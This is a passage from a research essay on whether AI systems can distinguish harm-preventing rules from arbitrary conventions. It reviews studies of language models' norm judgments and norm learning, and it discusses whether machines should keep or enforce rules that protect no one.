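| Don't take a neighbour's apples | 5 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Don't pick apples while facing east | 5 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

People give up as much to follow one rule as the other, so an algorithm that learns only from their behaviour gives both rules the same weight. It would also need to see the harvests to learn that one of the rules protects the neighbour.

The comparison can go wrong if people break rules mostly in bad years. Suppose drought cuts everyone's harvest from 6 apples to 4, and hungry people stop caring which way they face. Following the rule about facing east would appear to add 2 apples to the neighbour's harvest, though it does nothing for him. The learner would have to compare people who kept the rule with people who broke it in the same year. Researchers with a simulator can do better by running the same year twice, once with the violation and once without. Oldenburg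 and Tan made a similar comparison when they measured how different sets of rules affected the harvest, but they didn't give the results to their agents.

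## Can language models tell an important rule from a convention?

Language models can probably tell an important rule from a convention when the rule is familiar, at least when asked. Nobody seems to have tested whether they can do so for the rules of an unfamiliar group. Unlike the learners in the apple world, a language model has read a vast amount of people's complaints, advice and explanations, so it may recognise a rule against theft as important without seeing anyone's harvest. But that knowledge doesn't cover a rule that one village made up last year, which the model has to learn by watching.

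### What models know about everyday norms

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) compared models with 555 people in the United States. The people had rated how appropriate it is to do 37 things, such as laugh, fight or chew gum, in 15 situations, such as a church, a bus or a job interview. About 40 people rated each of the 555 combinations on a scale from 0 to 9. The researchers asked each model to estimate the average rating for every combination, then checked whether the model or the individual participants came closer to the real averages.

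| Model | Average error | Participants it beat | Participants it beat with whole-number estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

The comparison favours the models because they had an easier task. They estimated the group's average view, while each participant gave their own. A participant who doesn't mind swearing on a bus counts as inaccurate, even if she knows that most people do mind. Strimling and colleagues argue that people who rate appropriateness are mostly reporting a standard they share with others, but they suggest that future studies should give people and models the same task. Even so, an average error of less than one point shows that these models estimate Americans' views on manners well, and all four are now more than a year old.

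Some of the errors involve effects on bystanders. All four models rated mumbling at the cinema 2.1 to 3.0 points too low, and kissing there 1.5 to 3.0 points too high. Strimling and colleagues suggest that the models treated "mumbling" as a generally bad word and did not account for it being the least disruptive way to talk during a film. They also suspect that books and films contain many cinema kisses and few annoyed neighbours. These are guesses about two scenarios out of 555. If they are right, both errors are about who a behaviour bothers, which a model has to judge correctly to tell what a rule is for.

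The models also tended to make the same mistakes. Correlations between their errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60, so a second model is only a partial check on the first.

A rating of appropriateness doesn't show why something is inappropriate. If people gave belching in church and fighting in church the same low rating, a model could predict both ratings perfectly without being able to identify which act injures people.

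Asking a model how wrong an action is tests the distinction more directly. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) examined Delphi, an earlier AI system that judges actions people describe to it. The test included 16 harmless oddities, such as a man putting ketchup all over his chicken Caesar salad. People had rated these about 0.2 on a wrongness scale from 0 to 4, but Delphi called 11 of them wrong. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) used scenarios from the same collection and found that the newer models rated the oddities about 0 on average, except the Grok and Meta models, which rated them at least as severely as people did.

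This is progress on a fairly easy question, since hardly anyone punishes people for putting ketchup on salad. An AI system in a village has the harder task of recognising that a rule protects nobody even though everyone enforces it fiercely. The models' ratings of more serious violations may be a better sign. On average, they rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as more severe than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity as less severe. This pattern favours rules that protect particular people, but it could also lead a model to underestimate how much a traditional community cares about its other rules.

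No published test seems to have put Turiel's questions about authority and place to models released in 2025 or 2026. Such a test would need new examples, because models have probably read about the child in pyjamas along with the correct answers. *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024) asked people to compare evaluations written by humans and by a language model. The evaluations covered moral violations, such as punching a boy in the face, and conventional ones, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. On average, readers preferred the model's evaluations, especially for moral violations. The researchers had sorted the violations into the two types themselves, so the result doesn't show whether the model could tell them apart.

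### Do models judge theft and rudeness in the same way?

A model might give sensible answers about theft and table manners while handling both the same way internally. Some researchers have looked for a difference in the long lists of numbers that models use to represent phrases.

Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, combined the numbers that BERT, an early language model, uses to represent an action into a single score. The score runs from things one shouldn't do to things one should, with "kill people" at the bottom, and it agrees well with people's opinions. But a single score can't separate an act that hurts someone from one that only breaks a convention.

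*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) found more structure in newer models. The study looked separately for care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and found six distinct but overlapping patterns. They overlapped more than the patterns for a comparable set of non-moral concepts did. However, those concepts weren't other kinds of norm, so the six patterns might share something that rules of etiquette also have.

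*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) made the missing comparison using pairs of phrases that differ by a word or so. Each pair contrasts something better with something worse. In a moral pair, someone comforts or mocks a crying child. In an etiquette pair, a guest greets or avoids the host. Other pairs involve prudence, such as inspecting or forgetting a tent before a camping trip, or the quality of someone's work or reasoning. Five people who didn't know the intended categories rated the pairs, and the researchers kept 227 on which the raters largely agreed. Of these, 80 were moral, 107 involved another standard and 40 involved no judgement of anyone's conduct.

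The researchers ran the phrases through 14 open models with between 1 billion and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to find which attention heads produce the verdict. An attention head is a component that carries information from earlier words in a text to later ones. The researchers tested each head in the same way.

1. The model reads the worse phrase, such as "Mocking a crying child at the playground is morally", and the researchers record how strongly it favours words like "right" over words like "wrong" as the next word.
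2. The model reads the phrase again, but the researchers replace the head's output with what that head produced for the better phrase, about comforting the child.
3. They record how far the verdict moves. This is the head's effect, $e_h$.
4. They divide the size of the effect by the total for all the heads in the model, which gives the head's share:

$$\text{share}_h = \frac{|e_h|}{\sum_k |e_k|}.$$

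In each model, the researchers examined ten heads that an earlier search, on different pairs, had picked out as important for moral verdicts. These heads' share of the effect was no larger on moral pairs than on pairs about manners or prudence, which suggests that they don't specialise in morality. Their share on moral pairs divided by their share on the other norm pairs was 1.00 when the phrase ended in "is morally" and 0.90 when it ended in "is". The ratio was also close to 1 when the researchers compared moral pairs with each of the other standards separately.

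The models rely on these heads. When the phrase included "morally", disabling all ten heads weakened the typical model's preference for the better version by 23% on moral pairs and 28% on pairs about other standards.

Yet the models can tell the standards apart. The researchers gave them five example sentences, then asked them to complete phrases such as "Greeting the host when you arrive at a party is a matter of". The models rated the standard that people had chosen as the most likely of the five for 81% to 92% of the phrases, depending on the model. Guessing would match people's choice 20% of the time. When the models were wrong, they tended to confuse standards such as etiquette and aesthetics, or morality and prudence.

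A shared mechanism therefore doesn't mean that the model treats every rule alike. Information about the standard also has a small effect on the verdict. The researchers tested this in eight of the smaller models by removing the internal pattern associated with moral words. In seven of them, the removal weakened the preference for the better version of a moral pair by 2% to 11%, and affected other pairs less or not at all.

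When the phrase ended in "is", the typical model separated good from bad by 0.71 for moral pairs and 0.68 for other norms, on a measure that can reach 2. The measure reflects how likely the model rates a word like "good" or "bad" to come next, not how bad the act is, so the similar scores don't show that the model treats all rules alike. Someone can be equally sure that mocking a child and ignoring a host are bad, and still think the first is much worse.

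The categories also don't match the distinction between important and silly rules. Only 22 of the pairs are about etiquette, and even breaking those rules can do harm, since a guest who avoids the host may hurt the host's feelings. Many of the other pairs, such as the one about trimming a hedge neatly, involve standards that a group may not enforce. Driving on the left would be hard to place because it is a convention that saves lives.

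A smaller set of 23 matched pairs comes closer to testing the payoff definition. In one pair, somebody drives off without fastening a child's seatbelt in the first version and without fastening their own in the second. By the payoff definition, the rule about the child's belt is important and the rule about one's own is not. Liga and colleagues asked models what each phrase was a matter of, and in 84% of the pairs the models gave more probability to moral words for the version that endangers someone else. This difference didn't always appear in their verdicts. In 11 of 28 combinations of model and wording, the models separated good from bad more sharply when other people bore the consequences, and in none did they do so less sharply. This evidence is weaker than that from the main pairs because language models, rather than people, checked the smaller set.

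These results don't show how a model would act. Liga and colleagues measured the models' next-word predictions after short English phrases, and even the models built for conversation were given the phrases as plain text. When the models instead had to choose between two described options, only about half were affected more by disabling the ten heads than by disabling any of the random sets of heads the researchers tried. The largest model tested was also far smaller than the leading systems of 2026.

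A model can identify a serious problem without recommending that anyone act on it. *Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) compared four models' advice with the advice that members of an online relationship forum endorsed on 11,565 posts. The models identified many of the same problems as the members. But where members largely agreed and a post involved abuse or a threat to someone's safety, the models recommended leaving only about half as often as the members did. This isn't necessarily a failure by the models, because the forum's members may be too quick to tell people to leave. Still, the result means that a model's ability to label a rule as moral is weak evidence that it would prioritise that rule.

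### Learning a rule from silence

Wynn and colleagues studied what models can learn by watching a new group. In their game, three language models discuss 50 difficult multiple-choice questions. Two are established members of the group, and every message they write follows a hidden rule. The third is a newcomer, a small model called Gemma 3 4B. If the newcomer's latest message follows the rule, the members share their reasoning with it. If not, they reply with something unhelpful, such as "No response."

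This refusal is the sanction, and it comes with no explanation of what the newcomer did wrong. The newcomer has a reason to find out, because it answers more questions correctly when it can see the members' reasoning. At first it mostly watches the members talk to each other, but it takes part more often as the questions go on.

The researchers used 48 rules. Some require an emoji, a particular phrase or a certain number of paragraphs. Others involve invented words, such as a rule that messages must end with "klomble" or one that replaces "and" with "drendal".

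In the simplest version, the newcomer had only a record of its last ten discussions. It hardly ever followed the rule, and it answered fewer than 30% of the questions correctly. Using Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model, didn't solve the problem.

The instructions may partly explain this failure. They don't mention a rule, but they do tell the newcomer to look for constructive ways to restart the discussion if others won't engage. A newcomer who meets silence might therefore try to be friendlier or clearer instead of looking for a rule. The test is realistic, since visitors to a village usually aren't told that it has rules about feathers. But it measures two abilities together, suspecting that there is a rule and working out what it is.

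The researchers then added a separate "normative module" to edit each message before the newcomer sends it. They tried four designs for it.

| Module | How it works |
|---|---|
| Direct Edit | Rewrites the message to match the patterns in sample conversations |
| Infer + Edit | Describes the rule in a sentence or two, then edits the message to follow it |
| Contrastive | Compares the members' messages with newcomer messages that met with refusal, guesses the rule and keeps revising the guess |
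| Theory of Mind | Estimates what each member believes the rule is and how strongly they enforce it, then combines these estimates into one rule |

All four did better than memory alone. Direct Edit did best, following the rule about 61% of the time. Its instructions are only to make the message consistent with the conversations the model has seen, with no mention of rules or penalties. When every member follows a rule, the model can follow it just by copying the members.

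Results also depended on which model ran the module. Gemma 4 31B, the strongest of the three tested, followed the rules 69% of the time on average across the modules, against about 35% for both Qwen3 8B and GPT-5 nano. The gap was widest for Infer + Edit, at 63% with Gemma and 6% with Qwen. If the model describes the rule wrongly at the first step, every later edit will be wrong too.

More elaborate reasoning about the members' beliefs hardly helped. In a smaller test with six rules, the Theory of Mind module succeeded 20.0% of the time with Qwen. Adding estimates of what the members thought about the newcomer raised this only to 21.1%.

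Some failures may have little to do with understanding the rule. Models inserted a required symbol or phrase in about 61% of cases, but used a word exactly as many times as required in only 17%. A model might work out that "true" must appear exactly twice and then miscount. *NormGym* could separate failures to work out a rule from failures to follow it because it also tested models that knew the rule.

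Other failures are harder to explain that way. With Direct Edit, Qwen began 62% of its messages with "gramblix" when the rule required it, but only 1.6% with "zorbax" when the rule required that word instead. The two rules differ only in the required word, so a learner that had inferred the first should have been able to follow the second, unless the conversations it saw happened to make the second harder to learn.

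### Copying the habits as well

In these tests, the members had only the rule and ordinary conversation in common. To find out whether the models could tell a rule from a habit, Wynn and colleagues gave individual members quirks that nobody enforced. The better a model followed the rule, the more it also copied the quirks, and many models copied the quirks more often than they followed the rule.

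The written descriptions of the rule show that the copying of quirks wasn't just careless editing. In one group, messages had to include a lightning-bolt emoji. The Theory of Mind module correctly identified this requirement, but also listed a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish" as required in every message. In another group, the rule required a star, but the Contrastive module gave "velmish" as the requirement. These two modules, which use information about refusals, still copied some quirks, though fewer than Infer + Edit.

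The newcomer had enough information to do better. If one member leaves out the star and the other still talks to them, the star can't be compulsory. The newcomer can also experiment. Suppose exactly one of four candidates is the rule, and refusals are reliable. The newcomer sends a message with only two of the candidates. A helpful reply means the rule is one of those two, and a refusal means it is one of the other two. A second message, with only one of the remaining candidates, identifies the rule. At worst, the newcomer misses two rounds of discussion. Wynn and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, and call for systems that can evaluate whether the group would have refused a message without a particular feature.

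Copying everything may be a reasonable strategy when an unnecessary star does no harm and leaving out the lightning bolt shuts the newcomer out. Wynn and colleagues therefore limited the newcomer to 200 words, so that each copied habit would use up some of them, and told both the newcomer and the module about the limit. They also gave the members long-winded quirks, such as opening every answer with a sonnet or listing at least twelve numbered steps. A sonnet's fourteen lines, at about eight words each, would use up more than half of the newcomer's words.

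Preschool children copy pointless steps more selectively when copying wastes materials, but the models did not seem to make this adjustment. With every module that Gemma 4 31B ran, the newcomer's accuracy and rule-following both fell by more than half. Nearly all the other combinations also got much worse.

Wynn and colleagues conclude that the models kept copying, because accuracy fell most for those that had copied the most before. That is plausible, but the long quirks also fill the sample conversations with sonnets and lists, which could make a single emoji harder to notice. A model might then miss the rule even if it didn't copy the sonnets. Counting the sonnets the newcomer wrote would distinguish the two explanations better than measuring its accuracy.

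Stronger models may also be better at telling important rules from conventions. GPT-5.6 Sol didn't confuse habits with rules in *NormGym*, though that test was narrow. Wynn and colleagues used a 4-billion-parameter model as the newcomer and mostly small models in the modules, and didn't test the strongest systems of late 2026. Their results are good evidence that a model can follow a group's rule by imitation without understanding what the group enforces, but weaker evidence that every current model would do so.

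All 48 rules in this game are silly, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model could recognise an important one. The models in Liga and colleagues' study could often tell who would be harmed, but they relied on familiar words such as "child" and "seatbelt". Neither study tests whether a model can use what happens in an unfamiliar group to work out which of its rules protect people.

### An experiment with both kinds of rule

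Testing this would require a group that enforces an important rule and a silly one in the same way. For example, players in a game could each have a store of points and pull levers to gain more. The group forbids two of the levers, labelled "blick" and "toma". Pulling blick takes 4 points from another player, while pulling toma takes nothing from anyone. Players who see someone pull either lever refuse to trade with that person for the next turn. One player also rings a bell before every move, but only out of habit.

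The experimenter would swap the two levers' effects in half the groups, so a model couldn't identify the harmful one by its name. The newcomer would see every move, every refusal and the size of everyone's store. It would also see some violations that no other player noticed, so it could separate the damage done by the lever from that done by the penalty.

Stores should also rise and fall at random, because harm in real life is seldom so obvious. But the newcomer must see enough violations to detect the difference. Suppose the random changes have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the newcomer sees each lever pulled 25 times. The average change after a pull then has a standard error of

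$$\frac{5}{\sqrt{25}} = 1,$$

so a loss of 4 points would stand out clearly. A newcomer that still couldn't identify the harmful lever would be failing to use the evidence.

The experimenter could then change the circumstances in two ways. In one test, avoiding each forbidden lever takes an extra move, and the newcomer has time to avoid only one. In the other, the players announce that they will no longer penalise anyone for using either lever.

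| What the newcomer has learned | It can keep only one rule | Penalties stop |
|---|---|---|
| To copy the other players | Keeps either, and may waste moves on the bell | Keeps both, as long as the others do |
| Which levers bring a penalty | Keeps either | Ignores both |
| Which lever hurts other players | Keeps the rule about the harmful lever | Keeps the rule about the harmful lever |

The last row assumes that the newcomer wants to avoid hurting the others. A model that knew which lever was harmful but didn't care would look as if it had learned only about penalties. The experimenter should also ask it to predict what each lever will do to the next player's store. If it predicts correctly but keeps the wrong rule, the problem is its priorities. The experimenter could also tell it to maximise the group's total points and see whether its choice changes.

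A newcomer that picked a rule at random would keep the important one half the time. Its chance of choosing correctly in at least 28 of 40 independent groups would be less than 1%, so a moderate number of groups would be enough to detect a real ability. Two more conditions would help to interpret the score. If the experimenter hid the other players' stores and all other signs of harm, a newcomer that relied on them should choose correctly only about half the time. If the experimenter told the newcomer what each lever does, its score would measure how well it can apply the distinction when it doesn't have to discover it.

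Coordination conventions need their own version of the game. Each player could have a third lever that can be set to left or right, and two players who meet with their levers set differently would each lose points. The newcomer would watch a group that uses left, then join one that uses right. It should switch to right at once but still avoid the lever that drains its neighbour's store.

Giving the rules familiar labels would show how much a model relies on what it has read. In one such group, the rules might forbid taking a neighbour's apples and wearing a hat. The apples grow back instantly, so taking them does no damage, but a hat blocks light that the next player's trees need. A newcomer that could follow only one rule should follow the hat rule. If it followed the apple rule instead, despite clear evidence from the harvests, it would be relying on what it had read about theft elsewhere.

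## Should a machine keep and enforce rules that protect no one?

Suppose a machine in the Awá village has correctly learned that a rule against leaving sharp bamboo on the path protects people and that the rule about dark feathers doesn't. It should keep the bamboo rule, but it still has to decide whether to use dark feathers itself and whether to object when somebody else uses bright ones.

The most practical reason for the machine to use dark feathers is that the villagers might otherwise avoid it. The one man who uses bright feathers doesn't socialise with anybody, and a machine that people avoid can't help them much or learn much from them. Dark feathers are presumably no harder to attach than bright ones, so the machine gives up almost nothing by using them.

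The rule also means something to the people who keep it. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) points out that communities have fought wars over seemingly minor differences in ritual. Villagers who associate bright feathers with spirits and ancestors could reasonably take a machine's bright arrows as contempt from whoever built it. On Buss's account of manners, that would be a real failing even if nobody were materially worse off.

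### What happens when machines ignore silly rules?

In the 2018 model, silly rules are useful because they let people see who is willing to punish violations. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask, but do not answer, whether a large number of machines that ignore these rules (self-driving cars among human drivers, for example) would affect a group in the same way as a drop in the density of silly rules. The illustrative calculation below, which is not a published result, suggests that the effect could be worse than that of such a drop.

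Take a group with a silly-rule density of 0.9, in which 60% of members are punishers, and replace half of the bystanders with machines. Suppose that 60% of the machines are punishers too, but that they signal only when the rule is important. (This changes the order of play, because members of the original model signal before anyone learns which kind of rule applies.) People who see no signal assume that the bystander wouldn't punish anything. If $\theta$ is the share of punishers, $m$ the share of machines and $d$ the density, the share of bystanders who appear to be punishers is

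$$\theta(1 - md) = 0.6 \times (1 - 0.5 \times 0.9) = 0.33.$$

Bystanders are as willing as before to punish important violations. But membership is worthwhile only if more than half of the bystanders are punishers, so people who trust what they see will leave a group that still protects them, and they never discover their mistake. In a stable group, where members start with a tally of 30 punishers and 20 non-punishers, their average estimate of the share of punishers falls below 50% after about 30 meetings, only three of which involve an important rule.

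With these figures, this happens even if machines make up only about 19% of the group. Making them stricter about important rules hardly helps. If every machine punished every important violation, 80% of bystanders would enforce the important rules, but only 35% would appear to be punishers.

A group with fewer silly rules learns more slowly, but its members still see accurate evidence. Here, the machines' silence misleads people because they count it as evidence. If they knew to ignore it, they would have 5.5 informative meetings for every important one, as in a group with a density of 0.82, instead of ten, and their estimates would stay close to 60%. A machine that ignores the dress code could therefore do much less damage if it carried a notice saying that it reports theft but doesn't comment on clothes.

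Machines that enforce silly rules can mislead people too. Suppose they scold everyone who breaks the dress code but do nothing about theft. Then 75% of bystanders appear to be punishers, while only 30% would act against an important violation, and people stay in a group that no longer protects them. A company could easily build such a machine by accident, because cameras detect bare heads more easily than broken promises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ask whether silly rules would become less useful as signals if robots enforced them, as happens in this example.

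These results depend on the payoffs. The threshold is 50% because the model assumes that a victim gains as much when others keep an important rule as she loses when they break it. If she gained three times as much as she lost, the threshold would be 25%, and the group would survive with an apparent share of 33%. Leibo and colleagues object to models of this kind partly because the modeller has to choose such numbers, and small changes in them can produce very different results.

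Their own theory doesn't use payoffs. It describes a person as having something like a language model in the brain, trained on a culture, which predicts how someone like that person would behave in the same position. In this theory, a sanction matters mainly because it shows onlookers what is acceptable. For example, telling a friend that the prime minister behaved inappropriately affects what the friend expects of prime ministers, even though it doesn't punish the prime minister.

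On this account, machines that let bare heads pass without comment would weaken the dress code, because each unchallenged violation would set a precedent. The 2018 model implies that people would also lose confidence in the rule against theft, but this theory doesn't seem to. An experiment could test this by adding machines that ignore dress code violations to a group and measuring how much its members still trusted one another with their property.

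Leibo and colleagues argue that their theory is simpler because it needs only one mechanism and no list of preferences. That is debatable, since a network trained on a whole culture can contain far more assumptions than a table of payoffs.

### Reasons not to keep them

Some silly rules take a lot of effort to follow. A machine that spent four hours a day on arrows, as Awá men do, would have four hours less for anything else its owner or the village needed.

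Keeping a silly rule can also support an oppressive one. A machine that used the humiliating forms of address required by a caste code would add to the humiliation each time it used them. Leibo and colleagues accept that norms can be harmful and can persist because they suit powerful people. But they define a behaviour as normative if a widely shared pattern of sanctions encourages it, and this definition doesn't distinguish good norms from bad ones.

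*Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) also puts appropriateness at the centre, and defends the approach against the charge of relativism. It argues that although norms vary, researchers can rigorously study how people learn them, adapt them and resolve conflicts, and that the aim is to keep conflict from getting out of control. This may reassure someone who fears that any norm would be acceptable, but it offers less to a person at the bottom of a stable hierarchy, because a caste code can keep the peace for centuries.

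Machines could also preserve conventions that people would otherwise have dropped. In the model by Tomašev and colleagues, everyone has an AI assistant with a running picture of their values. At each step, the picture moves a fraction $\lambda$ of the way towards the user's current values, while the assistant's influence pulls those values a fraction $\alpha$ of the way back towards the picture. The user also moves a fraction $w$ of the way towards the values that suit society, which drift by $v$ per step. Leaving out random exploration and assuming that everyone lags equally, these rules lead to a constant gap between the user and society of

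$$\frac{v}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right).$$

Suppose that $v$ is 0.01 and $w$ is 0.1. Without an assistant, the gap is 0.1. With an assistant whose influence $\alpha$ is 0.2, the gap grows to 0.5 if the assistant learns slowly ($\lambda = 0.05$), but only to 0.14 if it learns quickly ($\lambda = 0.5$). Tomašev and colleagues likewise conclude that assistants which don't adapt can lock people into outdated values. Their model covers values in general, but an assistant that kept reminding its user to cover her head after her neighbours had stopped would have much the same effect.

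A machine can hold back change by continuing to follow the old convention, even if it doesn't influence anyone's values. Leibo and colleagues cite an experiment by Centola and others in which a whole group adopted a minority's convention once the minority reached about 25% of the group. If half of a group consists of machines that never join a minority, reformers need half of the people instead of a quarter to reach 25% of the group.

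In *Alignment is social*, Hadfield (2025) argues that AI systems should adapt as a society's norms change. This would keep a machine from falling far behind those norms. But if it adapted by copying the current majority, it would still side against every reform until most people supported it.

### When is it acceptable to break a rule?

People allow exceptions even to simple rules. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) asked people when it is OK to jump a queue. They analysed answers from 301 participants, who each read about a queue at a deli, at airport security or for a bathroom. There were 25 scenarios in all. At the deli, for example, one customer needs to replace a dropped spoon, one wants to buy a second soda, and one is diabetic and urgently needs sugar.

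The share of participants who approved of cutting in varied by degrees from one scenario to the next. If people had simply applied the rule "no cutting in", they would have said no every time. If they had allowed it for anyone who didn't want the main service, such as food at the deli, the scenarios would have fallen into two groups.

Participants also rated how much better or worse off various people would be, including the queue-jumper and those at the front, middle and back of the queue. Their verdicts correlated most strongly with their ratings of what would happen if everyone in the same situation cut in. Awad and colleagues take this as a sign that people ask "what if everyone did this?" when they judge an exception. Alternatively, people who already disapproved of an act may have rated its consequences as worse. Answering the rating questions first didn't change the verdicts, but this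 doesn't show whether the verdicts affected the ratings.

Queueing is an important rule because one person's patience saves other people time. A single violation of a silly rule does no material harm, so only the offence it causes weighs against convenience. The effects can be larger if everyone breaks the rule. In the earlier illustration, if 1% of bystanders were machines that ignored silly rules, the apparent share of punishers would fall only from 60% to 59.5%, but if half were, it would fall to 33%. A company that sells a million identical machines therefore can't treat each one as a lone exception.

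Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, offer a broader method for deciding when to set a rule aside. Ideally, they argue, everyone affected by a decision would negotiate an agreement that benefits them all. That usually takes too long, so an AI system should use cheaper approximations. It can simulate the negotiation, ask what would happen if everyone did the same, or follow a rule, which they treat as the stored result of an earlier agreement. In their formula, the system picks the method $m$ that maximises

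$$E\left[\prod_{i=1}^{N} \Delta u_i(x_m) - C(m, x_m)\right].$$

Here $x_m$ is the arrangement the method leads to, $\Delta u_i$ is how much person $i$ gains from it compared with not cooperating, and $C$ is how much computing, time or consultation the method uses. Multiplying the gains favours arrangements that leave nobody with very little.

Suppose a village requires people to smoke every part of an arrow, and only the village and the machine's owner are affected. Suppose also that a new negotiation would cost 2, an invented figure.

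| | Follow the stored rule | Negotiate again |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary times | 3 × 2 = 6 | 3.5 × 2 − 2 = 5 |
| Firewood runs short | 2 × 1 = 2 | 3 × 2 − 2 = 4 |

The machine should normally follow the rule without questioning it. When firewood runs short, the machine should ask again whether the rule is needed, and the village might agree that smoking the shafts is enough.

This approach can justify keeping a silly rule, because it counts anything people care about as a gain, not just material benefits. It also gives a reason to reject some oppressive rules, presumably including caste codes, because Levine and colleagues require agreements to be free of coercion, manipulation and deception.

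The formula subtracts a cost from a product of gains, so its result depends on the units. If everyone measured gains and costs in units a third of the size, following the rule in ordinary times would score 54 and negotiating would score 57, so the machine would reopen a rule it had decided to keep under the original units. Levine and colleagues present the formula as only one way to formalise their idea, and a different one might avoid this problem.

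A rule that arose by accident is harder to trace to an agreement. If the rule about dark feathers began as one respected hunter's taste, nobody negotiated it. The machine could try to predict whether the villagers would agree to the rule now, but it would need to understand what the spirits mean to them. A machine that got this wrong could find grounds to break any rule that interfered with its task.

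### Keeping a rule without enforcing it

A machine can use dark feathers itself and say nothing to a man who uses bright ones. The villagers would have little reason to shun it, and it wouldn't be joining in the mockery. But in the 2018 model, the useful information comes from people's willingness to punish, not from their obedience, so the machine would still need to make clear which rules it enforces.

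Enforcing a rule also takes better judgement than keeping it. A machine that isn't sure whether an exception applies can keep the rule anyway and usually waste only a little effort. If it punishes somebody by mistake, it hurts a person who may have had a good reason to break the rule. Identical machines would also all make the same mistake, whereas a person treated unfairly by one neighbour may find another who is more understanding.

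People don't help to enforce every ruling either. In her interview with Schmidt Sciences, Gillian Hadfield describes fieldwork among the Turkana of Kenya, whose elders settle disputes. The researchers asked people whether they would help to enforce a ruling that someone who stole a goat must pay three. People said they wouldn't feel the same obligation if the elders hadn't announced the meeting in all the villages, as they were supposed to. The researchers were still analysing the data at the time of the interview, and stealing goats does real harm, unlike breaking a rule that protects no one. Still, a machine could similarly check how a group arrived at a rule before helping to enforce it.

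In *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue that machines should enforce rules as well as keep them. They say that even police and courts depend on ordinary people's willingness to cooperate and to penalise those who don't. If AI agents took over much of the buying, selling and hiring and kept dealing with companies that flouted the law, those companies would have less reason to obey it. They therefore argue that the agents should refuse to do business with such companies.

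The essay's examples include unpaid court judgments, bribes and false reports to regulators. These violations hurt people, so the argument for machine enforcement is much weaker when the violation is harmless, such as breaking a rule about hats. Hadfield and colleagues themselves don't want agents to pressure business partners over which political party those partners support.

An agent will often be unsure what its community expects. Suppose a retailer's AI agent chooses suppliers, and a local official urges it to drop one who opposed his re-election. The essay proposes "Model Specification Institutions", in which citizens' assemblies, expert panels or juries would write standards, produce examples of acceptable behaviour and answer agents' questions about unclear cases. A retailers' association could set one up to make it a standard that its members' agents don't give in to political pressure.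 A village could use one to decide whether machines should comment on bare heads, and could change its answer later, which would reduce the risk of making the convention permanent.

These institutions don't exist yet, and they wouldn't necessarily protect people from oppressive rules. A jury from a community with a caste code might tell the machines to enforce it. Hadfield and colleagues say a democratic order should reflect everyone's equal worth and dignity. But a machine that refused the jury's instruction on those grounds would be putting a principle above the community's decision, and they warn against relying on fixed principles. They do leave room for deliberate violations that contest a norm. An agent should be able to tell these from its own mistakes, and should warn the person it works for about the likely consequences.

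The theory behind the essay assumes that agents rationally pursue their own interests, an assumption that Leibo and colleagues reject. But both sides think that newcomers learn norms by watching whom others punish. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), a forerunner of Leibo and colleagues' paper, also acknowledges Hadfield as critical to most of its ideas.

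In their research agenda, Hadfield and colleagues also propose ways to measure how well an agent fits in. They call an agent normatively competent if, after penalties are deducted, it does nearly as well across a range of communities as an agent that already knew each community's rules. A competent agent might just be good at not getting caught, so they add a measure of compliance called sanction regret. It measures how many more punishable actions an agent takes than the community's established behaviour would involve, whether or not anyone notices them, with later actions given less weight.

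Sanction regret gives every rule the same weight. An agent that went bareheaded ten times in a week would score far worse than one that broke a single promise and cost somebody their savings. To avoid this, the measure would have to weight each violation by the harm it does to other people, but existing norm-learning algorithms don't infer that harm.
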